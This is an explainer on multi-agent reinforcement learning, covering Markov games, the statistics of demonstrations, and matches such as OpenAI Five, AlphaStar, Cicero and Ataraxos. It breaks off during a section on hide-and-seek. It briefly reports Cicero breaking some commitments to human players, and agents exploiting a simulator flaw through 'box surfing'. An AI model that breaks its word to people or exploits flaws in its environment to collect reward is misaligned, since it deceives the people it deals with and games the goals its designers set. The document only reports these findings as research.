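# Multi-agent reinforcement learning demonstrations: what they show about agent behaviour and how far the results carry over

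## How agents learn together, and what a demonstration can prove

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training changes the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward collected over an episode, such as one match or one attempt at a task. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents into one environment, where each learns to earn more reward while the others are learning too. Researchers have applied it to board games, card games, video games, driving, warehouse robots and electronic markets.

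Much of what is publicly known about multi-agent reinforcement learning comes from demonstrations. A demonstration shows a system in action to establish that some behaviour is possible, such as agents beating a champion or building a shelter without being told to. Demonstrations are easily mistaken for experiments designed to measure how often a behaviour occurs or explain why.

### The Markov game

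The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and in 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it to learning agents. His reason was that the single-agent theory treats everything outside the learner as a fixed environment, which leaves no room for a second learner. In the form that Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give it, a Markov game consists of

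- a set of agents, numbered 1 to $N$;
- a set of states $S$, each a full description of the situation;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A^i$;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$, the probability of the next state given the present one and everybody's actions;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R^i$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

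At each step all agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The transition rule produces the next state, and every agent collects its own reward. Agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $a_t$ stands for the actions of all the agents together. So $V^i$ depends on every policy in the game, and agent $i$ controls only one of them. In many applications the agents also see only part of the state and must act on their own observations. The model is still in use: *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it, nearly unchanged, to agents built on language models.

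The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a small example in which two agents start in the top corners of an 11 by 11 grid, with two items near the centre. An agent can move in four directions, try to collect an item, or do nothing. Both agents have level 1. One item also has level 1, so either agent can collect it alone. The other has level 2, so both agents must stand beside it and try to collect it at the same step. The level 1 item gives a reward of 1/3 to the agent that collects it, and the level 2 item gives 1/3 to each agent. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, each step of delay reduces a reward by one per cent.

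Suppose both agents are beside the large item. If both collect, the item disappears and each earns 1/3. If one collects while the other does nothing, the state doesn't change and both earn zero. The value of "collect" therefore depends on what the other agent chooses, which an agent cannot see when it acts. Albrecht and colleagues trained agents on this task in 50 independent runs per method. One method used a single controller that chose among all 36 pairs of actions, and the other used two separate learners with six actions each. The separate learners improved faster, but both methods eventually learned the best joint policy, which takes 13 steps. In that policy, the agent on the right walks straight to the large item and waits, while the agent on the left picks up the small item and then joins it.

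### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

Changing the reward function can change the kind of problem, even on the same grid. In a shared-reward game, every agent receives the same reward, for instance +1 to both whenever either collects anything. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add to zero, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game (textbooks say "general-sum"), the rewards can be related in any way. The foraging task above is strictly speaking mixed-motive, since under the best joint policy the left agent earns 2/3 before discounting and the right agent 1/3.

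The standard example of a mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the textbook's version, two agents who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −3 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. An agent gets a higher reward by defecting whether the other cooperates (0 rather than −1) or defects (−3 rather than −5). Yet mutual defection leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation, and a situation with this structure is called a social dilemma.

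The reward structure also determines what counts as doing well. When agents share a reward, the team's return is a natural score. In a zero-sum game, a score means little unless we know the opponent, and a common goal is instead to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mixed-motive games often have several equilibria that reward the agents differently, and Zhang and colleagues list unclear learning goals among the field's basic difficulties.

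### Learning while the others learn

An agent that ignores the others in effect treats them as part of the environment. The transition rule it then faces is

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi^j(a^j \mid s),$$

where $a^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\pi^j$ for agent $j$'s policy. The policies $\pi^j$ change during training, so this rule changes as well, even if the physics of the world never does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the resulting world as non-stationary. The usual proofs that single-agent methods converge assume a rule that stays put, and they fail here.

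The Stag Hunt shows how separate learning can go wrong. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Early in training, when both choose more or less at random, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting hares earns 2.5. Each learner therefore shifts towards hares, which makes the stag an even worse choice for the other, and the pair can settle on 2 each when they could have had 4. Adding agents also makes learning harder, since with six actions each, three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. In practice, separate learners often do well, as they did in the foraging task, but there is no general guarantee that they will.

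Self-play is training in which an agent's opponents or partners are current or past copies of itself. (Albrecht and colleagues note that the term is also used more loosely, for any setting where all agents run the same learning algorithm.) Training against copies means that the opponent is always of roughly the right strength, and experience from every player's position can train a single policy. But the agent meets only the styles of play that its own training produces.

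Centralised training with decentralised execution deals with the changing environment by using more information in training than the agents will have during play. Typically, a second network, the critic, sees the full state and every agent's actions and estimates how good they are, while each policy sees only its own agent's observations. The critic is not used after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for cooperative agents. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) places it between full central control, which assumes something like fast, free and perfect communication during play, and fully separate learning, which assumes the least. Agents that coordinate without communicating may therefore have learned to do so with a critic that had information they lacked.

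### What counts as emergent

Emergent behaviour arises through learning among the agents, without being directly rewarded or scripted. The waiting agent in the foraging task is a simple example. The reward function has no term for waiting, but the large item gives a reward only when both agents are there. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe a much better-known example, hide-and-seek, in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They rewarded agents for seeing or staying out of sight, but not for touching objects, and the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. Emergent behaviour is still connected to reward. In both cases, the designers rewarded an outcome and the agents learned behaviour that raised the return.

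The same footage can have other causes. A designer may reward the act itself, write it into the environment or the agents, or train the policy to imitate records of people. These causes can easily mix, as they do in STAT, a task-allocation testbed that Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) present in *Coordination Matters*. When several agents pick the same task, the environment gives it to the nearest one and makes the others idle for a step. It then removes the task from every agent's options and holds the chosen agent to it until the work is done. A viewer would see agents dividing up the tasks and sticking to them, but much of that order comes from the rules. In one variant, Cardei and colleagues also penalised agents for picking the same task, so any drop in clashes under that penalty is rewarded behaviour. Imitation is hardest to rule out for agents built on language models, because the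 text they learned from is full of people cooperating, bargaining and deceiving.

Some authors define emergence more strictly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves the term for what a collective does but no member does alone, as when a termite colony builds a mound, and treats tool use by individual agents separately. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) requires a property that one cannot derive from the individual policies alone. These definitions suit questions about collectives, but it is hard to test whether a property can be derived from the individual policies. The looser definition is more practical because anyone with the reward function, the code and the training data can check whether a behaviour meets it.

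### Four claims and their evidence

People use demonstrations to support four claims: that a behaviour can happen (existence), that it happens regularly (reliability), that it holds with other agents and in other settings (generality), and that we know why it happens (explanation).

One recorded success proves only that a behaviour is possible, provided the record is genuine and the researchers have interpreted the behaviour correctly. When OpenAI Five, a team of trained agents, beat the reigning champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, one training run was enough to show that such a team could win such a match.

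Measuring how reliably a training method works usually means counting training runs, each of which is one complete training from scratch. Runs differ because the network's starting weights, the layout of each episode and some of the actions an agent tries are random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and different seeds give independent runs. A thousand matches played by one trained policy measure that policy well, but they count as only one trial of the method that produced it.

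Runs that differ only in their random seed can give very different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task with identical settings. The averages of two groups of five runs were significantly different (p = 0.0016), although the groups differed only in their seeds. Faster simulators have since made it practical to run more seeds, but results still vary between them. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two of those tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not match them, so the error bars were wider at 20 seeds than at three. Both studies used single agents, and there is no obvious reason to expect less variation when several agents learn together.

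For a demonstration the question is often just whether the behaviour appeared in a run or not. Suppose it appeared in 3 of 3. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, for which *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives the equations, contains every true frequency that the observed count does not rule out. For $x$ successes in $n$ runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the $p_L$ that solves

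$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p_L^k (1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025.$$

If every run succeeds, only one term of the sum remains, and $p_L^n = 0.025$. For three runs, that gives $p_L = 0.025^{1/3} \approx 0.292$, so the interval runs from about 29% to 100%. A behaviour that occurs in only 29% of runs would still appear in all three about one time in forty.

| Runs, all showing the behaviour | Lower end of the exact 95% interval |
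|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |

A demonstration needs six straight successes to put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate above 50%, and 36 to put it above 90%. Three failures in three attempts are also too few to refute a result, because the interval still includes success rates of up to 71%.

The choice of method matters when counts are this small. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, an approximation. For 50 successes in 50 seeds it gives 92.9% to 100%, which matches the exact interval to one decimal place. For 3 successes in 3, however, the Wilson interval starts at 44%. The exact interval is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true frequency. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs, fails here because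 every resample of three successes is three successes, so the interval shrinks to a point at 100%. It works better for average scores, but *Position* (2024) reports that bootstrap intervals needed at least around 100 seeds to be trustworthy in its tests.

All of this assumes that the researchers counted every run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* notes that published results sometimes came from the best few of several trials. If a paper reports three successes but leaves out seven failed runs, the exact interval for the success rate is 7% to 65%.

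Running more seeds does not show that a result generalises, because each seed repeats the same setting. Littman's paper contains a very clear early example. He trained agents on a two-player soccer game on a 4 by 5 grid. One policy was trained with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, against an identical learner. It won 99.5% of its games against random play and 76.3% against a hand-written player. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger solely to beat it, and the policy won none of about 1,200 games against that challenger. He attributed even the 76.3% partly to luck, because the policy had happened to learn a defence that was perfect against that particular hand-written player. Evidence for generality has to come from opponents, partners and conditions that were not used in training, preferably ones that somebody else chose.

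A score alone cannot explain how agents behave, because different causes can produce the same score. Cardei and colleagues found teams with nearly identical return that coordinated in substantially different ways. The penalty for clashing choices could also change how agents coordinated while barely affecting the return. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we cannot tell from a low reward alone whether the agents made incompatible choices or one of them played badly.

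Better evidence comes from changing the suspected cause, retraining, and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Littman did roughly this. He attributed the collapse to Q-learning's deterministic policies, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. A variant that plans for the worst-case opponent and can randomise its moves won 37.5% of games against its own challenger, where an ideal policy would break even. He trained only one policy per condition, so the comparison is weak statistical evidence, and his explanation rests mostly on the argument about deterministic play.

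## Matches against human players

Human players can serve as opponents that an agent never met in training. They choose their own strategies and look for weaknesses, and their rankings give a rough scale of skill. A win against them shows that strong play is possible. How much more it shows depends on the number of games, whether the opponents could try again, and which parts of the game the developers had left out.

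### How OpenAI trained a Dota 2 team

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, sees only the parts of the map near the team's units, and collects gold to buy equipment. A game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained between June 2018 and April 2019, chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game. Five copies of one neural network, with identical weights, played the five heroes. Each copy received nearly the same observations, plus an input identifying the hero it controlled.

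Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the training. It used self-play: in 80% of games the latest policy played against itself, and in the other 20% it played against an older version. The older versions kept the policy from forgetting how to beat strategies that it no longer used itself. Each stored version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the training system picked it with probability

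$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

Whenever the latest policy beat version $i$, the system lowered $q_i$ by $0.01/(N p_i)$, where $N$ is the number of stored versions. If version $i$ won, its score stayed the same. Versions that could no longer win therefore dropped out of the rotation. (Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that rarely chosen versions have fewer chances to lose.)

A reward for winning alone would arrive thousands of decisions late. The OpenAI team therefore also rewarded events that experienced players consider good or bad. Some of them were:

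| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, an important enemy building | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold, per unit | +0.006 | The hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | The hero in question |

Three adjustments followed. The team subtracted the opponents' average reward, which made the game zero-sum. It also shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, by a factor of $0.6^{T/10}$ after $T$ minutes, because heroes grow stronger and late events would otherwise dominate. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes thus paid $6 \times 0.6^3 \approx 1.3$. Finally, a setting called team spirit, $\tau$, shared rewards among teammates. If hero $i$ earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

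$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, then with $\tau = 0.3$ that hero keeps 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. With $\tau = 1$, each of the five gets 0.2. OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so the heroes first learned to fight individually and later to play for the team.

The reward covered so many events that much of what spectators saw was not emergent. Collecting gold and attacking buildings, for example, each had their own reward terms. But Berner and colleagues report that the final policy also moved heroes around the map much more than people do, although no term directly rewarded this. They add that the shaped reward probably influenced the style of play. When they based the reward only on winning or losing in a small experiment, the policy still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently,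 but it learned more slowly and stayed far below champion level.

OpenAI Five used hand-written rules, rather than learned behaviour, to buy items, choose which abilities to upgrade, manage the inventory and control the courier that delivers purchases. It also played a restricted version of the game, which included only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

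### The champion match and the public Arena

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. By the exact method from the previous section, this result is compatible with a true win rate against OG as low as about 16%.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. From October 2018 on, it won all twelve of its recorded games against professional teams, including the two against OG. But the policy kept training and the game changed between those matches, so the wins give only limited evidence about any single version of the policy. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since The International mainly to eight times more training compute.

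The choice of heroes, which the teams make in turns before a game, also matters. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 pairings of two five-hero teams, and OpenAI used the network's own predictions to estimate the chance of winning for each. A search program then made the picks. At a public match in August 2018, the system won two games against a team of very strong players (OpenAI, 2018). For the third, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for OpenAI Five. The network predicted a 2.9% chance of winning, and OpenAI Five lost. In the first game against OG, its predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. These are only the network's estimates, but they suggest that part of the advantage existed before play began. OG had to pick from an unusually small pool, and the policy had trained almost entirely on that pool.

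From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anybody play against OpenAI Five online, in what it called the Arena. The system played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the humans had abandoned the game, sometimes right after the heroes were known. OpenAI counted these as wins because its system never abandons a game. Excluding them lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 wins in 4,117 games).

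The Arena is more informative than the champion match, both because it had more games and because the players knew they faced a machine and could return with strange strategies that no professional would risk in a showmatch. OpenAI opened the Arena partly to find out whether such strategies would work. The bot lost 42 games to 29 teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games, and three others won three in a row. Some of these teams may have found a weakness they could use repeatedly.

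An average win rate is a poor way to detect whether someone has found a dependable method of beating the system. Ten losses are 0.14% of the games, so one team with such a method would barely change the average. The more relevant measure is exploitability, meaning how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed policy, and one opponent is enough to reveal it. Later attacks on Go programs found losing positions for systems with excellent average records. The Arena also gave people little time to search for weaknesses, since the average team played 2.3 games. Its results are good evidence that the system reliably beat the public, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against a professional team with a month to prepare.

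Neither event tested the other 100 heroes. The full pool allows about 22 quadrillion pairings of two teams, and OpenAI Five's pool covered roughly one in 4.6 billion of them. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. With the added heroes, the system played at about the 95th percentile of human players but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the OG match. OpenAI listed too small a network and too little training time among the possible causes. It thought the problem could be solved, but retired the system from competition without demonstrating a solution. It repeated the training once on the restricted game, in a run called Rerun, which produced a stronger policy.

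### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players each build an economy and an army and control up to hundreds of units in real time. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), and each race plays differently. DeepMind's system for the game, AlphaStar, had to deal with a problem that self-play often has in such games. Strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through them without improving.

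One known remedy is to train against a mixture of all past versions. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), this was not enough for StarCraft. Its developers reasoned that a friend who practises one nasty attack over and over can be a more useful training partner than a good all-round player. They therefore trained a league of agents, some of which existed only to expose the faults of others. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the procedure in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

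1. A network learns to predict human players' actions from recorded games. Every agent in the league starts as a copy of this network.
2. Three main agents, one for each race, train to beat everybody. They play partly against current main agents and partly against past members of the league. The more often a past member beats a main agent, the more often that agent has to play it. If three past members beat it in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, it meets them in those proportions.
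3. Three main exploiters train only against the current main agents. They need not be good at anything else.
4. Six league exploiters train against past members of the whole league and look for weaknesses that many of its members share.
5. From time to time, each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. The exploiters also return periodically to the imitation network, so that they look for new weaknesses instead of refining an old one.

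The process ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. Training still drew on human play. Agents received a penalty for straying too far from the imitation network, and in some games they received a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in smaller experiments, on one map and with one race. With main agents alone, the best agent reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the Elo scale, the gap between two ratings implies an expected score, and the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. Plain self-play did nearly as well as the mixed training on Elo (1,519 against 1,540) but forgot more. Its lowest win rate against its past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixed training. Without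 any human data, the rating fell to 149, below that of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. AlphaStar is therefore evidence for league training combined with imitation, not for agents learning StarCraft on their own.

The three main agents played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. An intermediate version of each agent played 60 games, and the final version started from that rating and played 30 more. The final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. On average, these ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players and at Grandmaster level, the highest league. Before any reinforcement learning, the imitation network was better than 84% of players.

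A ladder, where the service finds opponents of similar rating, gives a more representative sample of opponents than a showmatch. But the ladder opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and they had no series of games in which to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player who advised the project, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

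### People as teammates and negotiating partners

In Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person shooting game Quake III Arena, two teams try to carry off each other's flag, so a person can play alongside an agent as well as against one. DeepMind cites its agent for this game, FTW, and OpenAI Five as demonstrations of what self-play can do in modern video games. In a tournament DeepMind reported in 2019, people and agents played in both mixed and separate teams of two, on maps that were new to them. The agents won more often than even the strong human players. Two professional games testers then practised for hours against one fixed pair of agents and still lost most of their games. This follow-up resembles the repeated play that AlphaStar's evaluation lacked, but only two people took part.

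In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private between moves. Nobody can get far without allies, but promises are not binding. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combines a language model for negotiation with a separate system for strategic planning. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. A player can win through good negotiation or good moves, and the league score does not separate the two, so it does not establish that an AI had mastered negotiation, as many people concluded.

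Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate them. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Comparing results within each power is fairer, and Cicero was ahead for all seven. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0. For Italy, which requires careful coordination, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

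To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before the negotiations began, and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted persuasion as successful if someone suggested a different move and the player then made it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. Cicero broke fewer commitments to people than people did (0.76% of messages against 1.5%), although the program used to detect broken commitments was right about only half of those it flagged. Players nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other.

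The clearest test of whether sending messages helped came from 180 games without human players. Three of the seven copies of Cicero could send messages and four stayed silent. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about game moves, or random messages from old games. The best condition gained about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres.

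Tactics seem to explain most of Cicero's success, at least in these games. The evidence is less direct for games against people, because Cicero never played them without talking. People also knew that bots were present and became good at recognising them, so they may have ignored even good suggestions from Cicero because they came from a bot. Each round of negotiation lasted only ten minutes, which left little time to build the kind of alliances that strong human players form.

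### Stratego and Generals.io

The systems described so far date from 2019 to 2022. Since then, the cost of reaching top-level play in a difficult game has fallen sharply. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, and learns the identity of an enemy piece only when two pieces fight. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) played it well but did not reach the level of the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, introduced Ataraxos, which reached that level.

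Ataraxos learns by self-play from a random start. In games with hidden information, plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies because each has a counter-strategy. Sokota and colleagues reduce this cycling by pulling the policy towards random play, gradually weakening the pull and shrinking the policy updates together. A second network then learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, the system samples many possible arrangements of those pieces from this network, plays out each candidate move for up to 40 turns, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. Each move takes a little over a second.

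Ataraxos's main opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most successful Stratego player in history. They played 20 games over three weeks. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it, and he earned $100 for each win on top of a fixed fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If we exclude the draws and treat the games as independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate has a lower bound of 70%. Sokota and colleagues point out that the games were not independent, since Niemeijer changed his play as he learned. That makes the interval rough, but it also makes the result more informative than 20 games against unprepared opponents. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

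The results were closer in Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces per side. Ataraxos won four 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. It played the first of two series against Niemeijer without the search step and won 26 to 21 with three draws, a score that two equal players could easily produce. With search, it won the second 31 to 14 with five draws.

Training Ataraxos for Stratego cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate, partly from the recollection of one of DeepNash's developers, that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at those prices. Both figures cover training the final system, not the research that led to it.

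DeepNash also shows how much a program's ladder results depend on its opponents. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 counted games on Gravon, a Stratego website. Sokota and colleagues note that most strong players had left the site by then, and that those who remained did not know they were playing a fixed program. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues are a rival team, but the championship record supports their criticism. They offered to arrange a match between their system and DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that this was impossible because DeepNash's code no longer worked.

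Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game with an active online community, provides the largest recent record. Players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy's general, and they see only the squares next to their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self, with no human games to imitate and no league. The only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. To make early wins possible, they started training with the two generals close together and gradually increased the distance.

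Hand-shaped rewards still helped at first. In a separate experiment with four seeds per condition, agents with shaped rewards led by 150 Elo points after a day of training and by 90 after two. The final agent trained on about ten times as much experience and reached the top without shaped rewards. This doesn't prove that OpenAI Five could have managed without its reward table, since Generals.io is a much smaller game.

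During two months on the public ladder, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Against human opponents rated 100 or more, the strongest group, it won 110 of 158. Straka and colleagues rightly treat the ten standings as one long record, not ten independent tests. The agent beat the two highest-rated people 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. The first result is decisive, but the second is less so because the exact 95% interval for the win rate starts at about 49%. The first of these players also had far more opportunity to learn, over 256 games against the same fixed policy, than OG had in two games.

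Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro as the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, another hidden-information game. Players cannot see the whole board. Obscuro's main advance is in search during play, so the result bears less directly on learning agents.

Even long series like these do not measure exploitability. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the best possible reply to a policy is very hard to compute in large games, so researchers usually rely on matches against opponents that were not part of training. A human expert can search well for weaknesses over 256 games but may still miss one.

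### Were the comparisons fair?

Critics have questioned the fairness of these matches on grounds of speed, access to information and practice. OpenAI Five reacted to new events in 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. In laboratory studies, people typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. Berner and colleagues add that this figure probably underestimates reaction times during a real game, which would make the system's advantage larger. AlphaStar worked under a stricter limit of 22 actions per five seconds. When its developers loosened the limit in a smaller experiment, the agent got worse, possibly because it spent its training on fine control of units and learned fewer strategies. Speed is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaStar's rating. Speed hardly matters in Stratego, and Generals.io limits every player to one move per half-second.

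Access to the game is a more serious difference. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could currently see, all at once and without error, while a person has to look at a screen, move the view and click through menus. The developers said they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed. They conceded this was a limitation but did not believe it introduced significant bias.

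An experiment with AlphaStar suggests that such differences can matter. AlphaStar also received lists of units instead of pixels, but its final version had to move a camera to see some details. Among agents trained only by imitation, those without the camera restriction won 96% of games against a built-in opponent, and those with it won 87%. To address the question of fairness, DeepMind adopted the restriction and had a professional player, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, approve the conditions. He found the play fair and the control not superhuman. His approval is informed, but it isn't independent because he co-authored the AlphaStar paper.

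OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, far more than any person could. This difference in practice is irrelevant to which side plays better on the day, but it undermines any claim that the machine learns as well as a person does. OpenAI accepted that its methods needed amounts of experience that can be impractical outside simulation, and named reducing them as a next challenge. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, but that was still 163 million.

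People may also have had no practice against an opponent that plays like the machine. OG faced an unfamiliar style in a version of Dota 2 with 100 heroes missing, and had at most three games to adjust. AlphaStar's opponents did not know they had anything to adjust to. Niemeijer played 20 games over three weeks, with a cash incentive and time to prepare between games, and won one. Of the matches described here against a reigning or former champion in the full game, his gave the human side the best chance to find a flaw.

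## Simulated worlds where unplanned strategies appear

In other demonstrations, researchers put learning agents into a simulated world with a simple goal and watch for strategies that nobody planned, such as building shelters, passing a ball or haggling over prices. The agents have no human opponents to beat, so the value of a result depends on what the designers rewarded, what they built into the world, and whether the agents can use what they learned elsewhere.

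### The rules of hide-and-seek

The best-known example is OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment. Baker and colleagues placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Each episode had a new random layout of rooms and walls. The agents have ball-shaped bodies and can move, turn, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent sees what is in a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocks the view.

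An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. After that, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The only other reward term is a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square.

The hiders receive no reward during the preparation phase, so their actions in it are useful only for their later effects. The phase also gives them time to rearrange the world before the seekers can interfere, and most of the strategies that made the experiment famous depend on that.

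### Six stages

| Stage | Strategy | Episodes so far | Why the other team had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start | Seekers catch hiders who only run |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | About 25 million | Chasing no longer works, because the seekers cannot see into the shelter |
| 3 | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million | A shelter is unsafe while a ramp is free |
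| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million | Seekers need another way over the wall |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million | Any unlocked box can carry a seeker |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Not given | |

Baker and colleagues call this process an autocurriculum, a sequence of new tasks that learning agents create for each other by changing their strategies. When the seekers learn to use ramps, for example, the hiders have a new problem to solve.

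The seekers needed about 75 million episodes to discover ramps, but the hiders needed only 10 million to respond. The hiders probably learned faster because they could already move and lock objects, while using a ramp takes a long series of actions that is rewarded only at the end.

Baker and colleagues tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked, so the evidence for the stages goes beyond selected videos. Ramps moved more once seekers had learned to use them, and hiders locked more boxes during preparation once seekers had learned to surf. In that phase, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. That suggests some division of labour, though the gain is modest for a team three times the size. The final defence was also incomplete. One or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' reward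 kept falling even after they had discovered this defence.

### Is box surfing an invention or a flaw?

Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to its own body, even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent stands on a box and grabs it, the two are bound together, so the force moves both. A person standing on a crate cannot drive it across the floor this way.

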